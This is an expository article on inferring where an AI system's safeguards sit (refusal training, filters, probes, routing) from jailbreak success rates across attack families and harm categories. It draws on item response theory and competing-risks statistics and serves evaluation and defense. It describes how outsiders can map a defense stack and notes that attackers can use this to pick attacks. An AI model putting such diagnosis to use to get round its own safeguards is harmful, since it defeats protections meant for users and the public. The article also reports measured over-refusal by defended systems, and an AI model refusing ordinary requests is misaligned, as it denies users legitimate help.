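# Inferring where an AI system's safeguards sit from the pattern of its jailbreak failures

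## Where safeguards sit and what a failure profile records

An AI chatbot consists of a large language model and the software around it. Developers prevent harmful answers mainly by training the model to refuse or by adding separate programs that inspect inputs and outputs, and many do both. Each component that prevents harmful answers is a safeguard, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the system to give a harmful answer despite its safeguards. People outside the company usually see only requests and replies, but they can try many jailbreaks on many subjects and record which ones work. Inferring where the safeguards are from that record is a measurement problem, and most of the tools for it come from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests.

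Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware and gets a one-line apology. The model may have declined because of its training or because of the operator's standing instructions. A separate program may also have blocked the request before it reached the model, or cut off the answer partway through. The user sees the same thing in each case, and software that calls the model can have trouble telling them apart too. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, for this Anthropic model, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both arrive with the status "refusal". A second field names the category of classifier that acted, but that field can be empty.

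Experimenters who run every component themselves can count the refusals each one produces. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed one text filter in front of two models and sent 100 encoded harmful requests in each condition. The filter blocked 28 to 30 of them, and the models refused another 34 to 44 on their own, so the filter produced less than half of the refusals that a reader would have credited to it from a results table. The team used models with downloadable weights because a company that hosts a model may run its own moderation layer, which someone testing the hosted product cannot rule out.

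### What each safeguard can read

A component cannot react to something that never reaches it. If failures reveal anything about where safeguards sit, it is mostly for this reason.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers adjust the weights with examples and feedback until the model tends to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this the first line of defense, but one not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Trained refusal can draw on everything the model processes: the whole conversation, the operator's instructions, any images, and the answer so far. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, showed that copying weights between models can transfer some of this refusal behavior. In two pairs of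 models, they copied one type of layer from a safety-trained model into a counterpart with the same architecture but no safety training. They then tested each hybrid on 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The first hybrid refused 27 of the 30 and the second refused 17. On a different prompt set, the second hybrid refused only 4 of 30.

A model may also lack the dangerous knowledge, because the developer kept it out of the training data or removed it later. This safeguard doesn't examine any text or decide whether to refuse, so the system may try to help and produce something useless. The grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful, will probably mark that answer as safe. Tests of knowledge measure this safeguard more directly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues,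 2026) analyzes six benchmarks, one of which consists of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons and counts correct answers as unsafe. A model that knows little about anything will look safe on such a test. Trained refusal and missing knowledge are both weight-level safeguards.

The system prompt, a text that the operator places ahead of the conversation, is harder to classify because it sits outside the model but works only as far as training has made the model follow it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) makes the same point about most input-side defenses, which require the model to keep obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. System prompts can still help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on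 the company's consumer site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. A programmer who calls the model without those instructions does not get that improvement.

Filters are separate components that inspect the request or the answer and can block it; many papers call them guards or guardrails. An input filter reads some or all of the request, depending on its design. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to two text-only filters, which blocked 100 and 81 of them. When the same words arrived as a picture of text, neither filter blocked any, while a filter that accepts images blocked 99 either way. The text-only filters also let every harmless picture through, because no image ever reached them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also recommends that filters take in the conversation history, since a user can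 spread a harmful intention over several messages.

An output filter reads the answer, and in some designs it sees nothing else. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, for example, the model reviews its own answer in a fresh context. This reviewer sits where a filter would, but it has the same weights as the model it checks and may share its blind spots. Other designs show the filter both the request and the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared such an "exchange classifier" with an older pair of filters, one for inputs and one for outputs alone. Human testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Two jailbreaks are too few for a reliable ratio, and the systems guarded different models, but the lower rate is consistent with how the filters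 work, since an answer in coded language can look innocent without the question.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each fragment of text, rather than the text itself. It turns a weighted sum of these activations into a probability of harm. Because a probe draws on the model's own processing of a request, *AI Security Leaderboard* expects it to be harder to bypass in many cases than a filter that reads only text. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone. A probe's input depends on the model's weights, but the operator can switch the probe off without changing them, as with a filter.

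Routing changes what happens after a filter flags a request. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The user may then get a helpful reply, a poorer one, or a refusal caused by the weaker model's training. Routing also affects measured ability. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam, against 17.6 percent of the tasks that went to the substitute. Bricken and colleagues note that a programmer has to request the fallback in every call, and that a call without it returns a refusal, so a dataset may record either a refusal or the weaker model's response for the same prompt to Fable 5.

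Large commercial systems combine several of these components into a stack, a sequence in which any one safeguard can stop a harmful answer. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. The probe and classifier together decide whether to block, and on most interfaces Opus 4.8 takes over after a block. Fable 5.1 also has its own refusal training. A system's defense architecture is the full description of which safeguards it has, where they sit and what each can read. Even that description may be incomplete. Anthropic also mentions "account trust signals" among the factors in refining the safeguards of its Opus 5 models, so two testers could send identical text and get different results.

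### From single failures to a profile

The system under test is a deployment, meaning a model together with its safeguards, system prompt and settings. A tester attacks it with requests that vary by attack family and harm category. The attack family is the general way a jailbreak alters a request. Persuasion leaves the request readable and puts pressure mainly on trained refusal. An encoding tests whether a filter can read what the model can read. An optimized suffix is a string that a search program has tuned against some model. It tests the deployed model's weights more than the filters around them, at least if the program had no filter to search against. The harm category is the subject of the request. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, and harassment.

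For each combination, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield an answer judged harmful. The failure profile of a deployment is the table of these rates by attack family and harm category. Here is an illustrative one, with invented numbers:

| Attack family | Cybercrime | Biological weapons | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 24% | 2% | 31% |
| Encoding | 18% | 17% | 20% |
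| Optimized suffix | 12% | 1% | 15% |

The average of the nine cells, about 16 percent, is nearly useless as a summary. Biological requests almost always fail, except in encoded form, where they succeed about as often as requests on other topics. A text filter that covers only biology and cannot decode encoded text would produce this table. Refusal training that concentrated on plainly worded biological requests might also produce it, because different architectures can give the same profile.

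The table records the outcomes of the whole stack, but not which component acted. Its cells can also be coarse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of HarmBench with 25 requests in the harassment category, so one changed verdict moves a cell in that category by four percentage points. A system that refused every sensitive question would have a perfect profile of zeros. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems with attacks, therefore requires harmless requests alongside the harmful ones, to catch refusals unrelated to robustness.

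### Item response theory in its basic form

Raw success rates mix up two things, how well defended a deployment is and how hard the attacks on it were. A system that gives way to 10 percent of strong attacks may be safer than one that gives way to 5 percent of feeble ones. Schools have the same difficulty when pupils sit different exams, and item response theory (IRT) is the standard remedy. It predicts each response from a property of the respondent and properties of the question. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied to 192 language models, the models are the test-takers, the prompts are the items, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For failure profiles the test-taker is a deployment, and an item is usually one harmful request in one attack form. The two-parameter model is

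P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The latent trait θ (theta) is a deployment's general tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty b is the value of θ at which a deployment has an even chance of responding safely, so a stronger attack has a higher b. The item's discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of a safe response rises as θ passes b. None of the three is observed directly, so an analyst estimates them together from a large table of safe and unsafe responses. The zero point and unit of θ are set by convention.

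For example, if an item has b = 1 and a = 1.5, a deployment with θ = 0 has a σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(1.5 × (0 − 1)) = σ(−1.5), or about 18 percent, chance of responding safely. A better defended deployment with θ = 2 has a σ(1.5), or 82 percent, chance. If the discrimination a were 0.5 instead, the two chances would be 38 and 62 percent, and the gap between the deployments would shrink from 64 points to 24. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, so they rejected a simpler model with a single a for all items.

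With one θ per deployment, the model represents only how safe each deployment is in general. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when deployments from two groups have the same θ but different chances of responding to it safely. A difference in overall safety between the groups does not by itself produce DIF.

### Why the location matters

A filter protects only the deployment that runs it, while a weight-level safeguard is present in every product built on the weights and in any copy that someone downloads or steals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organizations can apply for access to Mythos. A low attack success rate for Fable on cyber requests is therefore weak evidence of how the weights would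 behave on their own. Even a weight-level safeguard may not be permanent, because small later updates to a model can weaken its trained refusals, as Zong and colleagues point out.

Filters are also easier to change. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier around Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A failure profile measured in July would have been out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

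Outside evaluators often have to infer a system's architecture because nobody has told them what it is. Some get better access. Anthropic, for example, gives certain external testers versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training. Regulators are in a similar position when they assess a developer's account of its own precautions, such as those Anthropic prepares under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A failure profile offers a partial check on such an account. Buyers also need to know where the safeguards sit. Benchmark scores already shape procurement guidelines, as Stewart and colleagues note, but a company that benchmarks a hosted service and then runs the bare model on its own servers is not using the system it tested.

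Developers need to know where the safeguards sit in their own stacks, perhaps more than they realize. Zhang and colleagues placed the text-only filters, which could not see images, in front of two models. With the cautious model, harmful requests in pictures succeeded only 4 percent of the time, and a developer could easily have credited the filter. With the permissive model, they succeeded 59 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent with no filter. A developer who replaced the cautious model with the permissive one and relied on the filter for protection would have lost nearly all defense against such requests.

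Attackers can use the same knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite work that determines, from outside a running system, whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it, and uses the result to choose an attack. Evaluators therefore have good reason to send a detailed diagnosis to the developer before they publish it.

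## What each arrangement predicts, and when predictions coincide

To infer where safeguards sit, an analyst must first work out which failure profile each arrangement would produce. Two simple models are enough to start with. In the first, one trained tendency to refuse decides every case. In the second, a request has to get past several safeguards that act separately. Each model gives a formula for the breach rate, the probability that a given attack on a given subject produces a harmful answer. The attack success rate in each cell of the profile estimates that probability.

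### One disposition or several layers

The first model is the item response model with every discrimination set to 1 and each item's difficulty split into an attack effect u and a harm effect v:

logit P(breach) = u + v − θ, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a breach, and θ has a minus sign because it measures the tendency to respond safely. Switching from one attack to another adds the same amount to the log odds in every harm category, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor in each.

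*Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial on theories of perception, derives this rule for a single decision that sums independent pieces of evidence and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ. Human word recognition follows the rule fairly well. When people try to identify a briefly flashed word, longer exposure and longer preceding context both help, and their effects add on the logit scale. Trained refusal would behave the same way if the network weighed a request's wording and subject as separate evidence in one decision, but that assumption may not hold for a real network.

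The second model is a stack of two safeguards, for example refusal training and a filter:

P(breach) = w × f.

Here w is the probability that the model gives way to the attack, and f is the share of requests on the subject that the filter lets through. Taking logarithms gives log P = log w + log f, so the effects add on the log scale rather than the logit scale. Switching attacks therefore multiplies the breach rate, rather than the odds, by the same factor in every harm category. The formula assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, that the attack affects only the model, and that the subject affects only the filter.

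### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with 80 percent of requests that use attack A and 20 percent of those that use attack B, whatever the subject. Also suppose that a filter lets through every request on subject X and 10 percent of those on subject Y, whatever the attack.

| | Subject X | Subject Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 8% |
| Attack B | 20% | 2% |
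| Breach rate for A divided by rate for B | 4 | 4 |
| Odds for A divided by odds for B | 16 | 4.26 |

The ratio of breach rates is 4 in both columns, as the stack model requires. But the odds ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 16 for X and (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.02 / 0.98) = 4.26 for Y. The one-disposition model does not allow this difference, which statisticians call an interaction. Given the other three rates, it would predict a breach rate of 0.54 percent for attack B on subject Y, while the stack model predicts 2 percent.

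Adding a third safeguard that lets through one in ten of whatever reaches it cuts every rate to a tenth, to 8, 2, 0.8 and 0.2 percent. The odds ratios become 4.26 and 4.02, so the interaction almost vanishes although the deployment is still a stack. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the probability and the two formulas nearly coincide.

By the usual large-sample approximation, about 180 attempts per cell would put the first interaction two standard errors from zero, while the second would need about 850,000. Well-defended deployments, which evaluators most want to understand, are therefore the hardest to diagnose in this way.

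The same problem arose in a psychology experiment by Schweickert, Fortin and colleagues (2014), reported in *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing*. Participants decided whether a word or letter belonged to a list they had memorized. On some trials they had to retrieve the list from long-term memory before searching it. If both steps have to succeed, the probability of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities. The researchers compared this product model with one in which the effects add in percentage points. With 7,620 responses, both models fitted very well, because participants were right so often that the product model predicted an interaction of only a tenth of a percentage point. The product model fitted better in a harder condition with a second task.

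### The choice of scale

The interaction in the worked example exists on the logit scale but disappears on the log scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some change of scale can remove any interaction that leaves the conditions in the same order. The example's interaction is of this kind, because attack A beats attack B on both subjects. If a single disposition produced breaches with probability e^(u + v − θ) instead of the logistic formula, it would generate exactly the same table as the stack. Finding the interaction is therefore evidence against the logistic version of the one-disposition model, but weaker evidence against a single disposition as such.

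Researchers who test whether two drugs reinforce each other face the same choice of scale. For responses between 0 and 1, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends the logit scale as a default, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. For failure profiles, the log scale is the obvious second scale to use, since the stack model implies it.

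An interaction is more informative when the order of the attacks flips between subjects, because no change of scale can remove the flip and neither formula can produce it. In the previous section's invented profile, persuasion beat encoding on cybercrime but lost to it on biological weapons. This rules out both simple models and means that some component in that deployment must react to the combination of attack and subject. That component could be either a filter or refusal training.

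Even a perfect fit to the product formula would not prove the arrangement that predicts it. Since the late 1960s psychologists have used the additive-factors method, which infers hidden stages of thought from how the effects of two factors combine. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses an experiment in which people named the color of a printed word. Pale colors and conflicting color words each slowed them down, and the delays added up. Two successive processes would explain this if each factor affected only one of them. Sternberg argues that additivity supports this two-part hypothesis but does not imply it, because other models also produce additive effects. However, all the alternatives developed by then contained distinct processes that responded to different factors, so the evidence for separate processes was firmer than the evidence for their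 order.

Likewise, for jailbreaks, a constant ratio of breach rates is evidence for separate safeguards that each respond to one factor, either the attack or the subject. If the ratio varies, the safeguards may not be separate, or one of them may respond to both factors.

### When safeguards fail together

The product formula also breaks down when safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the exact breach rate of two layers that see the same input as

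P(breach) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the layers fail and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The product model is the case ρ = 0. For attack B on subject Y in the example, p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.1 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the breach rate from 2 to 3.2 percent. A correlation of −0.12 would lower it to about 0.5 percent, which is what the one-disposition model predicts for that cell. If the other three cells stayed as they were, the stack would look exactly like a single disposition.

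Failures of the two safeguards can be correlated even when the safeguards are unconnected, because a cell can mix easy and hard requests. Suppose that half of the requests on subject Y are easy, and that under attack B the model complies with 40 percent of these and the filter passes 20 percent, while neither fails on the other half. The average failure rates are still 20 and 10 percent, so multiplying them predicts a breach rate of 2 percent. The real rate is half of 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Schweickert and colleagues had to answer the same objection to their memory data, since the average of a product differs from the product of the averages whenever the two quantities are correlated.

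Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements suggest that this effect is large. They attacked each of seven safeguards around one model separately, starting from the same 100 harmful requests, and compared which requests got through. Excluding a guard model that blocked nearly everything, the average correlation between two safeguards was 0.585. After they accounted for how readily the undefended model complied with each request, it fell to 0.171. Because the attacker tailored the prompts to each safeguard, these figures describe shared weakness on the same harmful goals and cannot be put directly into the formula, which requires identical inputs. They also attacked the assembled stack, and its measured breach rate was higher than estimates built from the separate results in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

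### The swap

Even if the product model fits perfectly and the safeguards are independent, the table does not show which safeguard is in the weights. In the worked example, the model responded to the attack and the filter to the subject. These roles could be swapped, so that the filter passed 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, while the model, because of its refusal training, always complied on X and complied on Y a tenth of the time. The four breach rates would be the same, because each is still the product of the same two numbers.

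Both halves of this swapped arrangement are realistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that measures how improbable a text is, and it blocked every prompt with an optimized suffix and none of the fluently worded ones. Refusal training that varies by subject also exists, as the comparison of two Qwen models below shows. If someone obtained the weights without the filter, attack A on subject Y would succeed 80 percent of the time in the original arrangement and 10 percent of the time in the swapped one. A tester cannot tell from the four breach rates alone which of these figures applies.

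Even if the tester knows which safeguard responds to which factor, the breach rates determine only the ratios between each safeguard's own failure rates. A slightly weaker model with a slightly stronger filter, or the reverse, could produce the same breach rates. If attack A succeeds 80 percent of the time on subject X, the model must fail against attack A between 80 and 100 percent of the time. If all the breach rates were a tenth as large, the model's failure rate against attack A could be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent. At 8 percent, the model would be fairly cautious and the filter would block nothing on subject X, while at 100 percent the model would never resist attack A.

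### What the first block hides

When one safeguard blocks a request, observers cannot see what the later ones would have done. Medical statistics has a similar problem, known as competing risks. A patient may be at risk of dying from both heart disease and cancer but dies of only one, and the record does not show how long the patient would have lived without that cause. The theory assigns each cause a potential time of death, and observers see only the earliest time and its cause.

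Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model with independent causes can exactly reproduce any observed data on times and causes of death, even if the sample is so large that it has no sampling error. Infinitely many models with dependent causes can reproduce the same data. A good fit therefore cannot confirm that the causes are independent, and survival estimates that assume independence can be badly wrong.

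Tsiatis gave an example with two causes of death whose potential times have the joint survival function exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂). If only the first cause existed, the chance of surviving to age t would be exp(−λt). An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would instead calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2), and could not detect the mistake from the observed deaths. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, two of the values Tsiatis used, the true chance of surviving to age 5 (in arbitrary units) is 61 percent, and the calculated chance is 17 percent.

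For a stack, suppose that a filter stands in front of the model and a tester sends 1,000 requests of type B on subject Y. The filter blocks 900, the model refuses 80 of the remaining 100, and 20 succeed. Without the filter, the model would have received all 1,000. It would have failed on those 20 and on anywhere from none to all of the 900 the filter blocked, so its own failure rate is between 2 and 92 percent. If the two safeguards failed independently, the rate would be 20 percent, but the counts give no reason to prefer that figure. Most outsiders have less information than this tester, because they don't know which component stopped each request.

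Separate tests of each part do not fully solve the problem either. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) cites Crowder's 1991 result that, even when the distribution of each potential time is known, the observed minimum does not determine how the two times depend on each other. The position is slightly better for a stack in which the filter and the model see the same inputs, because anyone who can measure each part's failure rate alone and the breach rate of the whole can solve Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula for ρ.

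Statisticians avoid this result by adding assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which observed characteristics of the individuals make the model identifiable. A later approach uses exclusion restrictions, which require that each of two characteristics affects one risk but not the other. The version in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (Hiabu, Lo and Wilke, 2023) needs characteristics that vary continuously, like age, but attack families and harm categories are discrete.

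Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, extends the approach to categories, and a 2 by 2 table is the basic case. To apply it here, read "survival" as getting past every safeguard, so that the four survival probabilities are the four breach rates. The analyst has to choose a family of dependence patterns with one adjustable parameter, which fixes a transformation φ. If both factors have an effect and each affects only one risk, the equation

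φ(P_AX) + φ(P_BY) − φ(P_AY) − φ(P_BX) = 0

holds at only one value of the parameter, the true degree of dependence. For independent risks φ is the negative logarithm, and the equation is the product rule again: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.2 × 0.08.

An analyst can use the equation from a single table either to test whether the safeguards are independent or to estimate how dependent they are, but not both. Estimating the dependence leaves no equation to check the other assumptions. Larger tables supply more equations. If these conflict, at least one assumption is false, but the data don't show which. The equation also stays the same when the two safeguards are swapped, so it can't distinguish between the two orderings. Akhmedov shows that a record of which risk occurred first removes the remaining ambiguity in how to divide survival between the two risks. In simulations where the factors had weak effects,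 adding this record often made an otherwise useless estimate of dependence informative. The equivalent for a deployed AI system is a log of which component stopped each request.

### Signatures and their rivals

Testers usually start by looking for conspicuous features in a profile, rather than by fitting these formulas. Some of these features point to a particular safeguard, but each has at least one other possible explanation.

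| Feature of the data | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rates change sharply between harm categories | A filter that covers only some subjects | Uneven refusal training, or a model that lacks knowledge of one subject |
| Harmful and harmless inputs get the same decision in one channel, such as images | A filter that never receives that channel | A filter that receives it but almost never reaches its threshold for blocking |
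| Block rates stay the same when the model changes | A filter that reads only text | A component that uses the model but happens to act alike on the attacks in the test |
| Breach rates are low everywhere | A strong stack | A cautious model without a filter, refusal of nearly everything, or weak attacks |

Resistance to attack can differ sharply between subjects even without a filter, though such a difference is probably what most tempts people to infer one, since developers do build filters for particular subjects such as biology. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason for caution. It compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. Neither had a filter. For each subject, the paper measured how much computation an attacker needed before half of the attempts succeeded, using attacks that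 put the request into ready-made templates. For the safety-trained version, harassment and bullying required the most computation, about five times as much as cybercrime, which required the least.

The training increased the effort needed for an attack most on harassment, misinformation and general harm. On another measure, the average risk an attacker gains per unit of computation, it made the model easier to exploit on some subjects. Ehghaghi and colleagues list these subjects twice. Both lists include cybercrime and illegal activities, but one adds chemical and biological harm and the other adds misinformation. They think the likely cause is unbalanced training data, and cite earlier work in which some subjects had more than three times the coverage of others, but they did not vary the data to test this.

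The fivefold difference in attack effort shows that weights alone can produce strong differences between subjects, but not that they can produce a sharp change from one subject to the next. Over all subjects, the template attacks succeeded within ten tries 83 percent of the time against the safety-trained version and 86 percent against the original, so much of the difference lay in how quickly an attack succeeded. A deployment where the same attacks succeed on nearly every cybercrime request and almost no biology request would be a more extreme case. A filter would be a more likely explanation there, although the model might instead lack knowledge of biology, which only a test of knowledge could rule out.

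Differences between attack families can also mislead, as the same pair of models shows. The extra training cut the success rate of attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the request from 98 to 75 percent. But the success rate of suffixes optimized on the model itself rose from 36 to 67 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which optimized suffixes do not resemble. An outsider who saw fluent attacks fail and suffixes succeed might infer a filter that responds to meaning but misses strange strings, even though there was no such filter.

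A constant decision in one channel is stronger evidence, because even a poor detector tends to react to something. The two text-only filters that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked no pictures of text, harmful or harmless. In text, both blocked harmful requests more often than suspicious-looking harmless ones, one by 22 percentage points and the other by 71. A filter that separates harmful from harmless requests in one channel but not at all in another is very likely blind to the second. Without that contrast, a constant decision can also result from a threshold set too high. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack received every prompt but blocked none under any attack, because no prompt in the test reached its threshold.

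The model's own refusals can hide the constant decision from an outsider. Zhang and colleagues tested a model, InternVL3-8B, with harmful requests in pictures. Behind a filter that reads images, 100 of 100 responses were refusals, and the filter produced 99 of them. Behind a text-only filter, 91 of 100 were refusals, and the filter produced none of them. The channel test therefore works from outside only if the model would answer a good share of harmful requests without a filter.

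Testing whether block rates stay the same when the model changes requires more access, because the tester has to put the same safeguards around two models and count blocks separately from refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests with two models, three of the five components that could block a prompt gave identical rates for every kind of attack. The researchers attribute this to these components inspecting the prompt without using the model, but elsewhere they describe one of the three, the filter for improbable text, as working from the target model's own probabilities. A probe that read the model's early layers also gave the same rate, zero, with both models for two of the three kinds of attack. Identical rates near 0 or 100 percent are weak evidence, because very different components can produce them. A rate that changes with the model is more useful because it rules out a filter that sees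 only the prompt, if the prompts were the same.

Low breach rates everywhere are the least useful evidence of where safeguards sit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model with no filter failed on only 3 percent of harmful requests in text and 6 percent in images, so no filter could have lowered these rates much. The attacks were plain requests, and harder ones might have revealed a difference.

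A low jailbreak success rate can also come from a system that refuses too much. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often defended models fully or partly refused safe requests, using 1,000 ordinary questions from real users and 200 harmless questions that contain sensitive words. Four of the defenses often had high refusal rates. Two others varied widely between models, so knowing which defense a deployment uses is not enough to predict how many safe requests it will refuse. Stacking defenses makes the problem worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83 percent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 percent estimated from its separate defenses.

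A tester can use harmless requests to detect a deployment that refuses indiscriminately, but not to distinguish a cautious model from a good filter, because both allow ordinary questions. To distinguish those two, the tester needs either attacks strong enough to raise breach rates above the range where the two formulas agree, or a way to see which component refused.

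## Collecting responses that can bear the inference

The formulas in the previous section compare cells that differ only in the attack or only in the subject. If a tester tries persuasion on one set of cybercrime requests and encoding on another, milder set, the success rates may differ because of the requests rather than the attacks. To avoid this, the tester can use a crossed design, writing a set of requests for each harm category and sending every request in every attack form to every deployment.

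Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, built a biomedical test this way. They wrote 24 scenarios, four in each of six research areas, and put each scenario into four framings with five wordings per framing, for 480 prompts. Because every framing covers the same 24 objectives, any difference between framings is a difference in how a system responds to those objectives.

A tester can try different attack families on the same requests and compare the results request by request. The tester can't do this across harm categories, because a request for ransomware can't also be a request for harassment. A comparison between categories therefore always depends on which requests the tester chose for each. Each category needs many different requests, and repeating a few is a poor substitute.

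### Choosing requests and controls

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe one way to choose requests. Their benchmark, from an industry consortium, uses 24 requests in each of 11 categories. They tried about 12,000 candidates on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked these by how many systems responded safely, and two reviewers picked from the top 75 in each category. Most systems resist the selected requests when asked plainly, but some don't, so an attack has room to make a difference. Because of this selection, the success rates are a poor guide to cybercrime or hate requests in general.

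Some "harmful" requests in published sets are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 requests. In some categories, the plain versions of these requests had succeeded 80 to 94 percent of the time. Of the ten requests about political activity, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. In a failure profile, such a category would look like a subject that a filter does not cover, even if the filter covered it perfectly.

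The attacks also have to be the same for every deployment, and the tester should finalize them before testing. Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on three models they meant to keep out of the test. They later noticed that one of the three was among the eight systems tested and had also helped generate the prompts for one attack. The results may therefore exaggerate that model's weakness.

The design should include the unaltered harmful request as a control, to show what the attack adds. In Maple and colleagues' data, the unsafe-response rate across eight systems rose from 11.1 percent for plain requests to 18.7 percent under attack, but three of the systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate: these systems failed to understand the altered requests, they recognized the alteration and refused,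 or the grader misread their answers.

The second control, a matched harmless request in the same attack form, would help separate them. A model that cannot decode an encoding will also fail on an encoded question about cooking, while a safeguard that reacts to the encoding itself will refuse the question. Encoding attacks had low success rates in the benchmark, between 12 and 15 percent, and an analyst might credit a filter for these rates when some of the models could not read the text.

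Harmless requests can also reveal what a safeguard reacts to. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In nearly all 16 configurations, the agents refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, which suggests that the wording of the tasks triggered both. Someone who had run only the hazardous tasks could have mistaken the refusals for detection of the hazards.

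### Recording what happened

Each attempt ends in one of five ways: a filter blocks it, the model refuses, the model gives a harmless answer, the model gives a harmful answer, or a transport error such as a timeout prevents any response. An attack success rate merges the first three outcomes, but an analyst who wants to locate the safeguards needs to record them separately. The analyst should also exclude transport errors from the calculation. If the interface does not reveal what produced a refusal, it is better to record "refusal, source unknown" than to guess.

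*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a test unrelated to jailbreaks, shows how much the coding of responses can matter. It tested 25 AI models on invented documents with a logic puzzle hidden in them. The provider's filter blocked 585 of the 600 attempts by one model, Claude Fable 5.1. Another attempt failed because of a transport error, and the other 14 produced answers. Averaged over all 600 attempts, the model's score for recovering facts was 0.023 out of 1, by far the lowest of the 25. On the 14 puzzles it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, a range that includes the best model's average. The puzzles that happened to pass the filter are not a fair sample, though several were among the hardest.

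Eisner treats the overall score as a lower bound and does not rank the model on it. Filters blocked all 120 of Claude Opus 5's puzzles in formal notation but let through many of those written as prose, and they blocked none for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a jailbreak test, the same mistake would inflate the model's safety score, because the 585 blocks would count as safe responses. A reader might then conclude that the weights resist attack when hardly any attack had reached them.

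Counting a block as a refusal is reasonable when measuring the safety of the whole deployment. Zhu and colleagues do so, but they also report the blocks separately, including 93 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, about a fifth of its prompts. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) also codes a block as a refusal, but marks it in the data so that an analyst can later tell blocks from the model's own refusals.

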